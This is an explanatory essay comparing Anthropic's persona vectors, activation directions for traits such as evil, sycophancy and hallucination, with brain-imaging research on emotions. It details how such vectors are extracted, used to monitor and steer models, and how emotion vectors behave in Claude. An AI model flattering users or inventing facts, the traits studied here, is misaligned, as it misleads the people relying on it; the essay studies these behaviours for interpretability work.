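# Persona vectors and the comparison with brain areas active during emotions

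## What Anthropic compared with the brain

A persona vector is a pattern of activity inside a language model that goes along with a character trait, such as a habit of flattering the user. Researchers can strengthen the trait by adding the pattern to the model's activity, or weaken it by subtracting the pattern. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, introduced the term on 1 August 2025. *Persona vectors* (2025), its announcement for the general public, calls these patterns "loosely analogous to parts of the brain that 'light up'" when a person's mood or attitude changes.

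Anthropic called persona vectors "loosely analogous" to parts of the brain but never specified in which respects the two are alike. It later used the same phrase for a quite different comparison, between a training method and a vaccine. The brain comparison also matches a pattern in the model with a part of the brain, although a pattern can spread over a whole network and a part has a specific location.

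### From a trait to a vector

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the model computes a list of numbers called an activation. In models of the size Anthropic used, the list has a few thousand numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern of changes to these numbers. For example, the first number might go up, the third go up half as much, and the rest stay the same. Any activation lies more or less strongly along a given direction, just as a ship sailing north-east also moves partly north.

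*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) traces the idea that directions can carry meaning to Word2vec, a system that predates today's large language models and turned words into lists of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives a list close to the one for "queen", and persona vectors apply the same arithmetic to character.

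Anthropic demonstrated the method on two fairly small open models, Qwen 2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and not on Claude. The procedure starts from the name of a trait and a description in ordinary language. From these an automated pipeline writes pairs of opposing instructions, one to bring the trait out and one to hold it back; VentureBeat gives the pair "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". The pipeline also supplies questions, and the model under study answers them under both kinds of instruction. Researchers record the activations over the course of each answer and average them across its tokens, so that every answer contributes one list of numbers per layer. Then they average over all the answers that show the trait, average over all those that do not, and subtract:

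v = m₊ − m₋

Here m₊ is the average activation with the trait, m₋ is the average without it, and v is the persona vector. Each layer has its own v. According to Lambert, the final persona vector is the one from the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

Other teams have since used the method. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, made a vector for altruism in Qwen 2.5-7B from 50 moral dilemmas, each with five altruistic and five non-altruistic instructions. A second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, scored every answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept only the pairs in which the altruistic answer scored at least 50 and the non-altruistic one scored less than 50. They worked mainly at layer 20 of 28. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of open models, covers 53 traits with 40 questions for each.

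The label on a vector depends on who decides which answers show the trait, and that is often another language model. Sun and Zhang used the same model to sort the answers and later to grade the results, and they concede that this may be circular.

The average m₋ comes from answers the model gave when instructed to avoid the trait, so it is not a neutral baseline. This made it hard for Sun and Zhang to interpret readings taken without any instruction, which were about as low on altruism as those taken under selfish instructions. The model may be selfish by default. Altruism and selfishness may also not be opposite ends of one line, in which case a low reading on the altruism vector means only that altruism is missing. Sun and Zhang leave both possibilities open, and a single contrast between two averages is not enough to tell which is right.

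### Reading and steering with three numbers

The persona vector is the average activation with the trait minus the average activation without it. In an invented example with three numbers instead of thousands, these averages are (3, 1, 2) and (1, 1, 1), so the persona vector is v = (2, 0, 1).

Now the model produces a new answer, with activation a = (2, 4, 1). To see how strongly it points along v, multiply the matching numbers and add up the results: 2×2 + 4×0 + 1×1 = 5. The same sum comes to 3 for the average without the trait and to 8 for the average with it. Five lies two fifths of the way from 3 to 8, so the new activation projects 40% of the way towards the trait. As a formula:

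p = (a − m₋)·v / (v·v)

The dot means multiplying and adding, as above. The projection p is 0 at the average without the trait and 1 at the average with it. Sun and Zhang report the plain sum a·v, which ranks answers in the same order but doesn't set the two averages to 0 and 1.

The largest number in the new activation, the 4 in the middle, doesn't affect the result because the middle number of v is zero. An activation of (3, 0, 1) contains less activity overall but projects 80% of the way. So when Anthropic writes that the "evil" vector tends to "light up" before an evil response, it means that this weighted sum is high, though the most active positions in the network may contribute nothing to it.

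The projection can be measured at different times. At the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything, it already contains information about the upcoming answer, and Anthropic's monitoring relies on this.

Steering uses the same vector in the other direction, to change the activation:

a′ = a + αv

The number α sets the strength. With α = 1, the activation (2, 4, 1) becomes (4, 4, 2), and its projection rises from 40% to 140%, above the average for answers that show the trait. Each unit of α adds 100 percentage points, whatever the starting activation. A negative α subtracts the vector and lowers the projection. Researchers usually apply the change at every token while the model writes.

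The arithmetic also makes it less surprising that strong steering damages the text. The 2026 audit stops at α = 2.5. Sun and Zhang tested values up to 5 in both directions and found that the text became incoherent towards the extremes, with the model occasionally switching between English and Chinese. At α = 5, the activation has moved five times the distance between the two averages, which is probably well outside the range the model reaches without steering. These strengths are not directly comparable across studies, though. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) scales its steering vectors by the typical size of an activation at the layer in question, so a coefficient of 1 would represent a different amount of steering there.

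Anthropic uses steering to show that the vectors affect traits. Projections alone show only that a vector is correlated with a trait. If adding the vector makes the model flatter its user, then the vector affects flattery, though it may affect other things too.

### Traits, moods and emotions

Anthropic's sentence puts character traits alongside "moods or attitudes", but psychologists distinguish between them. A trait is a lasting disposition, so an irritable person tends to be irritable from year to year, though not at every moment. A mood lasts for hours or days. An emotion is a short episode with a cause, such as anger at a referee's decision.

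Researchers disagree about how to distinguish moods from emotions. In *Distinguishing Mood and Emotion*, Lane (2026) relies on a review by Beedie and colleagues, who examined more than 100 academic definitions and asked 106 people to describe the difference in their own words. Scholars and laypeople largely agreed that emotions are brief and follow an identifiable event, while moods last longer and have no clear origin. In *The Challenge of "Defining" Emotions*, Ortony (2025) considers duration a poor guide, since some moods pass in minutes and some emotions last for hours. For Ortony, an emotion has to be about something, as when someone is relieved that a particular thing did not happen. A gloomy mood may have a cause, but it is not about that cause. Ortony regards traits as tendencies or summaries of how someone behaves, rather than as states.

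Ortony's test applies better to language models, which can get through a long conversation in seconds and have no equivalent of a bad afternoon. It also shows that Anthropic uses "trait" for two things. The projection of one answer onto a persona vector is a momentary state that varies with the prompt. The level around which a given model's projections usually settle resembles a trait, and training can shift that level. Anthropic calls the traits of language models "highly fluid", which would be an odd description of a person's character but is a fair one of the momentary readings. "Mood" is arguably a better word for those readings, though the match is rough.

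The traits are also a mixed group. Anthropic concentrated on evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making up facts), and ran further experiments with politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. In a person, apathy and optimism could count as moods, but a tendency to make up facts hardly could. None of the seven is an emotion in Ortony's sense, because nothing in the method for extracting the vectors specifies what the state would be about.

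In later work at Anthropic, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 171 emotion concepts, such as "desperate" and "loving", in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosopher's assessment of this and similar research, describes the method. The model read short stories in which a character feels one particular emotion, and the researchers subtracted the average activation for the stories about all the other emotions. Persona vectors use nearly the same arithmetic, but they contrast a trait with its absence, and the activations come from the model's own answers rather than from text it reads.

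### The comparison before and after 2025

Zou, Phan and colleagues borrowed from neuroscience before Anthropic did. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), they named their method for finding directions "Linear Artificial Tomography", after the medical technique that images the body slice by slice, and they call one application of it a "LAT scan". They liken its steps to those of neuroimaging, in which researchers design a task that should evoke a concept, collect the activity, and fit a linear model to it. They compare removing a direction to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists examine what a damaged brain can no longer do. They also write of a language model's "moods". Their usual way of computing the direction is more elaborate than Anthropic's, since they take the line along which the differences between paired activations vary most. However, the simple difference between two groups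 did best in one of their comparisons.

The comparison in that paper is mostly between procedures. When Zou and colleagues do take a position on how the brain works, they choose what they call the Hopfieldian view, in which thinking consists of patterns of activity across populations of neurons, over the Sherringtonian view, which explains thinking by the connections between individual neurons. Neither is a theory of brain areas. In 2023, the brain's counterpart to a direction was therefore a pattern across a population of neurons, which fits the mathematics better than the "parts of the brain" in Anthropic's announcement two years later.

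Field's August 2025 article for The Verge, *Anthropic studied what gives an AI system its 'personality'*, took the comparison more literally and left out the qualifier "loosely". It compared the research with doctors using sensors to see which areas of the brain light up, then described areas of the network lighting up and researchers watching whether "the sycophancy area" becomes active. Jack Lindsey, the Anthropic researcher whom Field interviewed, kept to the technical term, saying, "If you coax the model to act evil, the evil vector lights up." The published method represents sycophancy as a set of weights spread over a layer's activation, some large and some close to zero, rather than as an area. Field did warn readers that AI has no real personality, but the article described the network's structure carelessly.

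Among other outlets, InfoQ (2025) wrote that researchers test persona vectors once they "are localized", which suggests a specific location. VentureBeat and The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* accurately described them as linear directions and as patterns of neural activity, respectively.

Researchers who built on the method have mostly turned to geometry. Lu and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, extracted vectors for 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and describe a "persona space" in which the ordinary assistant occupies one region. A region of persona space is a range of values that activations can take, not a physical part of the network in the way that a brain area is part of the brain.

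The boldest wording came in May 2026, when Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads its research on the inner structure of models, spoke in the Vatican at the presentation of a papal encyclical on AI. He said, "We find structures that mirror results from human neuroscience" (*Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah's remarks on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical "Magnifica humanitas"*, 2026). "Mirror" implies a much closer match than a loose analogy. Olah named no particular finding, so the sentence cannot count as a claim about persona vectors and may refer to other work. He then listed internal states that "functionally mirror" joy, fear and grief, and added that he did not know what this meant.

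Williams quotes the passage and contrasts it with the more guarded language of the emotion-vector study. In that study, Sofroniew and colleagues point to "important disanalogies" with human emotions. They present their results as evidence that a model represents emotion concepts and that these representations influence its behaviour, but they do not claim that the model feels anything. They still find it useful to attribute "functional emotions" to the model to explain what it does.

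## What brain imaging shows about emotions

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects small changes in the oxygen content of blood in the brain. Neuroscientists use statistics to turn these measurements into coloured maps, which are the source of the phrase "light up". The whole brain is active all the time, even though a region on such a map seems dark until an emotion changes its activity.

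### From blood oxygen to a coloured map

Working neurons use oxygen, and the body responds by sending more blood than they need. In classic experiments on the brain's sensory areas, the percentage increase in blood flow was two to four times the percentage increase in oxygen use. The blood in an active area therefore becomes richer in oxygen, which slightly changes its magnetic properties, and the scanner detects that change. Neuroscientists call this the BOLD ("blood-oxygen-level-dependent") signal. It takes a few seconds to develop.

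A single reading is hard to interpret on its own, so researchers compare two conditions. A study of fear might show people frightened faces and neutral faces, then subtract the signal for the neutral ones, much as Anthropic subtracts one average from another to get a persona vector. The scanner divides the brain into voxels, cubes a few millimetres across that each contain many thousands of neurons. For each voxel, the researchers test whether the difference between conditions is reliably above or below zero across participants. They colour the voxels that pass a statistical threshold and leave the rest blank, so a blank voxel may still have been very active in both conditions.

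Epp, Castrillón and colleagues scanned 40 people while they did mental arithmetic and while they did an easy task with letters (*BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, 2023 preprint, published in Nature Neuroscience in December 2025). In the areas where arithmetic raised the BOLD signal, the average rise was 0.37%, which gives an idea of the sizes involved.

Epp and colleagues tested whether the BOLD signal tracks oxygen use by estimating oxygen use separately with other MRI measurements. In about 40% of the voxels with a significant signal change, the two moved in opposite directions. For arithmetic, this happened in 31% of the voxels where the signal rose and 66% of those where it fell. They attribute this to some brain tissue meeting extra demand by extracting more oxygen from the blood, without a matching increase in flow. The Technical University of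 Munich's press release *Why blood flow is not a reliable indicator* (2025) associated an increased signal with reduced activity "in around 40 percent of cases", but the study's figures for increases alone were 31% in the arithmetic comparison and 12% in a memory task.

The finding has not held up well. Goltermann, Huth and Büchel (2026), in *Opposing BOLD signals and oxygen metabolism largely arise from statistical uncertainty*, reanalysed the data of 38 of the participants. Estimates of oxygen use varied so much from person to person that 77.2% of the voxels showed no reliable change in oxygen use. Where the signal had risen, oxygen use had reliably risen too in 26% of voxels and reliably fallen in only 0.4%. Where the signal had fallen, however, oxygen use had reliably risen in 14.6% of voxels and reliably fallen in only 1.7%. Huth had also shown in a simulation that measurement noise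 could produce about 40% disagreement even if the two quantities always moved together.

The reanalysis does not settle whether the two measures agree in most voxels, but there is now little reason to think that a rising signal often accompanies falling activity. A falling signal is still hard to interpret, though this matters less for emotion research than the headlines suggested, because the two large comparisons of individual emotions discussed below counted only increases.

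### Regions for single emotions

In 1890 the psychologist William James wrote that emotions either have special centres in the brain or use the centres that already serve sensation and movement. The locationist view takes the first option. It holds that each emotion category has its own region, active consistently (whenever the person has that emotion) and specifically (during no other emotion). The best-known version has four pairings:

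- fear and the amygdala, a small structure deep in each temporal lobe
- disgust and the anterior insula, a fold of cortex hidden at the side of the brain
- anger and the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes
- sadness and the anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of each hemisphere

The evidence for pairing each emotion with a brain area is uneven. The evidence for fear includes many experiments in which rats learn to expect a shock, and studies of patients with amygdala damage who have trouble recognising fear in faces and voices. People with damage to the insula and nearby structures report less disgust. The case for anger relies on research about aggression, but an angry person may sit still, and a predator attacks without anger. The case for sadness relies on research about depression, which involves much more than sadness.

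Constructionists take James's second option. The psychologists Kristen Lindquist and Lisa Feldman Barrett, for example, argue that an emotion arises when the brain uses past experience to interpret signals from the body. It may interpret a racing heart as fear on a dark street, but as a symptom in a doctor's waiting room. The networks involved also serve memory, language and attention, so the same regions should be active during many emotions, and also when no emotion is involved.

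Lindquist's group tested the two views against each other in a 2012 meta-analysis and described the method in its *Supplementary Materials*. They collected 240 comparisons from 91 studies, published from 1993 to 2007, in which healthy adults experienced or perceived anger, sadness, fear, disgust or happiness. Every comparison subtracted brain activity in a neutral condition. The group analysed feeling an emotion separately from perceiving it in someone else's face, body or voice. They also treated each comparison, rather than each active spot, as a unit, so that a study would not count for more just because it reported more spots.

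None of the four pairings of an emotion with a brain region was confirmed. Relative to the rest of the brain, the amygdala was more consistently active when people perceived fear than when they perceived other emotions, but in a direct count of comparisons it was about equally likely to be active for the others. It showed no consistent increase when people felt fear, though it did when they felt disgust. The pairing of the anterior insula with disgust came closer, since the region was linked to both felt and perceived disgust, but the left insula was also linked to anger. In other experiments, the anterior insula responds to a distended stomach and to awareness of one's own movements, which suggests a broader role in sensing the body. The orbitofrontal cortex was linked to disgust rather than anger in the main analysis, although a secondary analysis linked its left side to felt anger. The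 anterior cingulate was no more consistently active in sadness than in other emotions. Across the whole brain, every region that was active for one emotion was active for at least one other.

Lindquist's group acknowledged that the test was harder for locationism to pass than for constructionism. Locationism predicts a specific region for each emotion, while constructionism predicts only that the same regions recur across emotions. The results are therefore stronger evidence against the four emotion-region pairings than for any particular constructionist theory. They also can't rule out specialised circuits too small for a scanner to separate.

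### How a second meta-analysis told emotions apart

Two years earlier, Vytal and Hamann had reached what looks like the opposite conclusion from much the same literature in *Neuroimaging Support for Discrete Neural Correlates of Basic Emotions*. They combined 83 studies, mapped where the reported activity clustered for each of the same five emotions, and compared the maps in pairs. All ten pairs differed significantly somewhere in the brain. The method seems to have mattered. An older meta-analysis had divided the brain into eight large sectors and failed to separate happiness from sadness. When Vytal and Hamann applied their method to the studies from that meta-analysis, it separated the two.

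In *What can neuroimaging meta-analyses really tell us about the nature of emotion?* (2012), Hamann replied to Lindquist's group with this result. He also argued that meta-analyses and brain imaging alone cannot settle the dispute, and that the two views are compatible enough to combine.

He has a point, because the two groups tested for different things. Two emotions can be distinguishable without either having a region to itself. If the amygdala is active in studies of both fear and disgust, but more often in those of fear, that difference is enough to separate the two maps. Vytal and Hamann's figures fit this pattern. The largest clusters for fear were in the left and right amygdala, at 5,616 and 4,248 cubic millimetres, but disgust also had an amygdala cluster of 1,352 and anger one of 128. Their results give even less support to the traditional pairing of sadness with the anterior cingulate,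 where they list clusters for happiness, anger, fear and disgust but none for sadness.

Lindquist's group also objected to the method. It did not correct for cases where one study reported several active spots close together, so a single study could carry too much weight. Vytal and Hamann also pooled felt and perceived emotions, because they were looking for the core that all aspects of an emotion share. In many of the studies they used, people looked at photographs of faces. A person can recognise fear in a photograph without feeling afraid, and the 2012 analysis linked the amygdala with perceiving fear but not with feeling it. Felt emotion is the relevant kind for Anthropic's comparison, which is about a person's own changing moods.

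In *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect*, Lindquist, Satpute and colleagues (2016) used 397 studies, with 914 comparisons and 6,827 participants, to test how the brain handles feeling good and feeling bad, which are more basic than fear or anger. They favoured the explanation that one flexible set of regions serves both. They found little evidence for a single system that rises and falls along a scale from bad to good, or for two independent systems that handle good and bad separately.

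This conclusion is rightly limited to activity that fMRI and similar methods can measure. Recordings from single cells in the monkey amygdala show that some respond more to juice and others more to an unpleasant puff of air. One voxel would contain both kinds of cell, so fMRI could miss the difference. Even single cells don't divide strictly, since some in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex respond equally to both stimuli.

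### Fear without an amygdala

Scans show which regions are active during an emotion, but not which ones the emotion requires. Studying patients with brain damage can help identify the required regions. The best-known of these patients is S.M., a woman whose amygdala was destroyed on both sides by a rare genetic disease. In 2011 Feinstein and colleagues reported that she showed no fear when they exposed her to live snakes and spiders, took her through a haunted house and showed her frightening films. This is what one would expect if the amygdala is the fear area.

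Two years later, in *Fear and panic in humans with bilateral amygdala damage* (2013), Feinstein and colleagues had S.M. and two other patients with similar damage inhale air containing 35% carbon dioxide, which makes people feel they are suffocating. All three had panic attacks. The researchers concluded that fear and panic do not require the amygdala, and distinguished fear of threats in the outside world from fear that starts with a signal inside the body.

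A locationist could claim more narrowly that the amygdala is the region for fear of external threats, which fits S.M. quite well. But they would then have to split fear into at least two kinds with different biology and give up the idea that the category as a whole has a region. Three patients are also a small sample, and a brain may reorganise itself over years with damage. Still, any one of these three cases of fear without an amygdala is enough to show that the amygdala is not necessary for every instance of fear.

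### Patterns spread across the brain

An emotion could have a recognisable pattern of activity across many brain regions even if it has no region of its own. Researchers look for such patterns by decoding. They train a program called a classifier to sort brain activity by emotion, using labelled examples, and then test it on activity without the labels.

*A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (Wager et al., 2015) used 148 imaging studies with 2,159 participants to build a model that identified which of five emotions a study had investigated. The model was right 66% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and its accuracy for individual emotions ranged from 43% to 86%. No emotion was contained in a single brain region or system, and the patterns spanned the cortex and deeper structures. However, the model classified the combined results of whole studies,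 which is much easier than identifying what one person feels at one moment.

Barrett, who worked on that study, has since argued against treating such patterns as the signature of an emotion. In *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis Does Not Provide Evidence to Support the Existence of Basic Emotions* (2017), Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett point out that the pattern a classifier learns is a statistical summary that need not appear in any instance of the emotion.

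An invented example with three voxels shows how this can happen. Suppose that one episode of fear activates voxels A and B, another B and C, and a third A and C, while calm episodes activate at most one voxel. A classifier that adds up the activity in all three voxels will sort every episode correctly. Yet each voxel is active in only two of the three fear episodes, and no episode activates all three. So a classifier's success shows that the activity contains information about the emotion, but not that the episodes share a pattern.

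Conventional brain maps also hide differences over time, because they average a sequence of activity into one picture. In *Dynamic fMRI networks of human emotion*, Janssen and colleagues (2026) followed brain activity through trials of more than 25 seconds, in which people watched a short emotional film clip, made a decision about the emotion and rested. They found four networks that each spanned the whole brain and had their own time course. The first to become active included regions for perception and for evaluating emotional content. Two later ones supported interpretation and decision-making, and the last matched the default mode network, which is typically active when people have no outside task. The emotional content of the clips affected the layout and timing of all four. Some of the sequence surely reflects the task rather than the emotion, since people outside a scanner are rarely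 asked to classify what they feel.

### From activity back to emotion

Most imaging experiments start with an emotion and look for the activity that goes with it. Popular accounts often go the other way: someone's amygdala lit up, so they must have been afraid. Neuroscientists call this step reverse inference. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the strength of the conclusion:

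P(E | A) = P(A | E) × P(E) / [P(A | E) × P(E) + P(A | not E) × P(not E)]

P(E | A) is the probability that the emotion E is present given the activity A. P(A | E) is the probability of the activity given the emotion, which an experiment on fear can estimate. P(E) is the probability of the emotion before seeing the scan. People often leave out P(A | not E), the probability of the same activity without the emotion. If it is zero, the activity proves that the emotion is present. If it is as high as P(A | E), the scan adds no information, however reliably the emotion produces the activity.

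The locationist claim is that a brain area responds consistently and specifically to one emotion. If A is activity in the area and E is the emotion, then P(A | E) should be high and P(A | not E) should be near zero. Evidence on fear and the amygdala casts doubt on both. The amygdala also responds to disgust and to things that are merely new, unusual or uncertain. People preparing to give a speech to an audience, which frightens many of them, have shown reduced amygdala activity.

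Reverse inference can still provide some evidence. In 2006 the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack applied Bayes' rule to a database of imaging studies. He looked at Broca's area, a region long linked to language, and found that activity there raised the probability that a study involved language from an assumed 50% to 69%. This is useful evidence, but much weaker than the phrase "language area" suggests.

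Whole-brain patterns may indicate an emotion more reliably than activity in single regions, because fewer other states are likely to produce the same pattern. The formula still applies to them. Wager and colleagues' model classified studies into five emotions, with no option for studies that weren't about emotion. Its 66% accuracy is therefore not the probability that someone is afraid when a scan resembles the fear pattern. To estimate that, one would need to know how often the pattern appears in people who are in pain, surprised or doing mental arithmetic.

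## Whether a direction in a model resembles a brain area

Anthropic's comparison could mean that a persona vector has a location, as a brain area does, or that it becomes active and fades as a mood does. It could also mean that models and brains organise emotions in similar ways, even if they differ physically.

### Directions and locations

A brain area has a position, so a stroke can damage it and leave distant areas intact. A direction in a language model has no such position because it consists of weights on all the numbers in an activation, and other directions put different weights on the same numbers.

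In an invented example, a model's activation has two numbers. Flattery adds 1 to both, while pessimism adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. The directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and their dot product is 1×1 + 1×(−1) = 0, so more flattery doesn't change the reading for pessimism. An answer that is both flattering and pessimistic has the activation (2, 0), where the second number is zero because the two effects cancel. Neither number alone measures flattery, since both traits change both numbers.

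Two numbers allow only two directions that are independent in this way, and 512 numbers allow only 512. Many more fit if they can overlap slightly. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* (2023) describes a layer of 512 neurons, the simple computing units of a network. Researchers split the layer's activity into more than 4,000 features, such as Hebrew text or legal language, each a weighted combination of neurons. Most of these features were not visible in any single neuron.

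The order of the neurons in a model's layer is arbitrary. If an engineer shuffled them but kept each one's connections, the model would compute the same thing. Distance matters in a brain, where neighbouring neurons share blood vessels, and fMRI depends on this shared blood supply.

Decoded brain patterns resemble persona vectors more closely than brain areas do. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum over voxels, which is the same calculation as projecting a model's activations onto a persona vector. Clark-Polner, Johnson and Barrett's objection to decoded patterns also applies to persona vectors. A persona vector is a difference between averages, so it need not appear in full in any single flattering answer. Researchers can add the vector to a model's activations and see what changes, whereas neuroscientists cannot write a decoded fear pattern into someone's brain in the same way.

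Both fields also risk finding patterns that mean nothing. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found voxels that seemed to respond, because it did not correct for the large number of voxels tested. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that probes and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights. A persona vector is therefore more convincing if it outperforms random directions or vectors from an untrained model.

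### What single neurons add

Neurons do have fixed positions in a model's wiring, but for years they seemed too muddled to interpret. A famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argued in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread such examples and that most neurons are understandable. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

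A month later, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's fellowship programme, supported part of this. Earlier researchers had mostly asked what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap also looked at what it contributes to the model's output. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model that Anthropic had used for persona vectors, responds to two unrelated prompts, one about who wrote the fourth Gospel and one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program. In both cases, the neuron promotes the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

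This matters for persona vectors because of how neurons act on the activation. Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by how active the neuron is. If the first neuron has activity a₁ and fixed vector w₁, and so on, their combined effect on the projection onto a persona vector v is proportional to:

a₁(w₁·v) + a₂(w₂·v) + a₃(w₃·v) + …

Researchers could list the neurons that push a model towards sycophancy and give the location of each. The list would be incomplete because the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, also changes the activation. If a handful of neurons produced most of the effect, it would be reasonable to say that sycophancy has a location in the model, or at least a few locations.

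Some behaviours seem to depend on few neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 neurons were enough to control one grammatical behaviour. Facts involve more neurons, since Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many to make a model get a fact wrong. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the information was still readable despite being spread out. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap selected neurons by what activates them and what they add, and steered models with these neurons about as well as with trained methods.

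Predicting ordinary text takes far more neurons. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied in one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some had mixed roles. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. These counts cover everything a model needs to predict a token, and sycophancy alone may need far fewer neurons.

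According to the neuron findings, the components of a trait can be traced to specific neurons. But the trait itself is still a sum of contributions from neurons that may be scattered across many layers, so calling it a brain area would be a stretch.

In another sense, models may localise character more than brains do. Williams points to evidence that a model's behaviour in character depends on a fairly small "persona space", whereas human personality seems to emerge from many processes, with no single explicit representation. But a small persona space is one with few directions, and each direction can still involve every activation in a layer.

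### How long an emotion vector stays active

Moods are easier to compare with emotion vectors than with persona vectors, because researchers have tested how long emotion vectors stay active. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) extracted emotion vectors from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote. For each of 171 emotions, it wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics. The researchers averaged the activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. They then subtracted the average over all emotions, which cancels out anything that all the stories have in common. A reading on the "sad" vector therefore compares sadness with other emotions rather than with no emotion. They also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of unrelated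 features.

The vectors respond to more than emotional vocabulary. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for help getting more. When the researchers raised the dose from 1,000 to a life-threatening 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" vector became more active in the model's later layers, although the user sounded just as cheerful.

The activity of an emotion vector follows the text closely. In one conversation, a user asked for ways to keep young, low-income players spending money on a game with chance-based mechanics. The "anger" vector was active while the model reasoned about the harm this would do, somewhat less active when it refused, and much less active when it offered to help with something else. This resembles a short emotional episode more than a mood, which would probably carry over into the next topic.

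Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a state that did persist. They created dialogues in which an introduction gave a character an emotion, and the character then expressed it, hid it or talked about something else. They trained a classifier to identify which of 15 emotions the character had from the model's activations. On dialogues not used in training, it was right 39% of the time when the character discussed a neutral topic and 71% to 83% of the time in the other conditions, compared with 7% for guessing.

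These results did not generalise, although they look like evidence of a lasting state. When the researchers applied the classifier's directions to a large collection of ordinary documents, the readings were very low, and even the passages with the highest readings had little recognisable emotional content. The researchers concluded that the classifier had probably learned quirks of the dialogues.

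A lasting state could still exist in a form that a linear classifier misses. The model could also recompute the relevant emotion when needed, using attention to retrieve stored information about earlier tokens. Earlier text does have some lasting effect. When a user wrote that a marriage had been going "really good" rather than "really hard", the "happy" vector stayed more active in later layers through an identical sentence about an anniversary party. The difference was especially clear just before the model's reply. A person's mood can colour a neutral subject in the same way, but through continuing activity in the brain and body, whereas the model may only be retrieving information from earlier text.

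The comparison therefore works better for traits and short emotional episodes than for moods, which fall between the two in duration. Training produces something like a trait. Williams reports that, in the same study, the final stages of training raised the average readings for emotions such as "brooding" and "reflective" and lowered those for "playful" and "spiteful", with a similar pattern in neutral and difficult situations. Individual readings rise and fall like short emotional episodes, but a search for a persistent state resembling a mood failed. "Mood" thus fits a momentary reading on a persona vector less well than it first seemed, although the search covered only emotions in one model and does not rule out mood-like persistence for sycophancy or evil.

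Neither "trait" nor "mood" describes hallucination well. A stable tendency to invent facts sounds like a trait, but whether an answer is a hallucination also depends on the facts. The same readiness to answer confidently can produce a correct reply about a well-known city and an invented one about an obscure village. The hallucination vector may therefore track a related behaviour, such as giving specific details without the knowledge to support them, or even deliberate invention, since the method extracts the vector from answers to instructions that encourage hallucination. The closest human equivalent is probably a habit of guessing, which people would not usually call a mood.

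### Similar maps of emotion

A model could organise emotions as people do even if it has no moods. Sofroniew and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the directions along which 171 emotion vectors varied most. The main direction accounted for 26% of the variation and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The next accounted for 15% and separated calm, reflective states from more intense ones.

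Researchers compared the model's emotion directions with ratings from a study of people, using the 45 emotions that appeared in both lists. The correlation was 0.81 for valence (how pleasant an emotion is) and 0.66 for arousal (how intense it is), where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring these correlations shows that the directions account for about 66% of the variation in the valence ratings and 44% in the arousal ratings.

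This match is strong, but it is weak evidence about brains. Sofroniew and colleagues do not find it particularly surprising, and they expect that a simple embeddings model, which turns text into lists of numbers, might show similar structure. Embeddings of the emotion words alone might too. People write about joy and excitement in similar contexts, and a system can learn this pattern without doing anything else that an emotion does. The human data in the comparison are also ratings, not brain scans. Imaging studies have found little support for a single brain system whose activity rises and falls between bad and good, so the model's tidy valence direction looks more like the ratings than the scans.

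Du Changde, He Huiguang and colleagues compared models with the brain more directly in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 4 December 2026. The journalist 赵 (Zhao Guangli, 2026) writes in *硅基生命？* ("Silicon-based life?") that they avoided asking models to name emotions because a model might repeat labels from its training. They showed a multimodal model 2,180 short videos that evoke different emotions, three at a time, and had it choose the one whose emotional effect differed most from the other two. A language model did the same with written descriptions. The team used more than 12 million such choices to calculate 30 numbers per video for each type of model.

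The team then used the multimodal model's numbers to predict fMRI activity in people who had watched the same videos. The predictions were at least as good as those based on human emotion ratings in the temporoparietal junction, which helps people understand one another, and in other regions involved in social thinking. The model's numbers still predicted brain activity after the team removed the effects of visual content, movement and general meaning.

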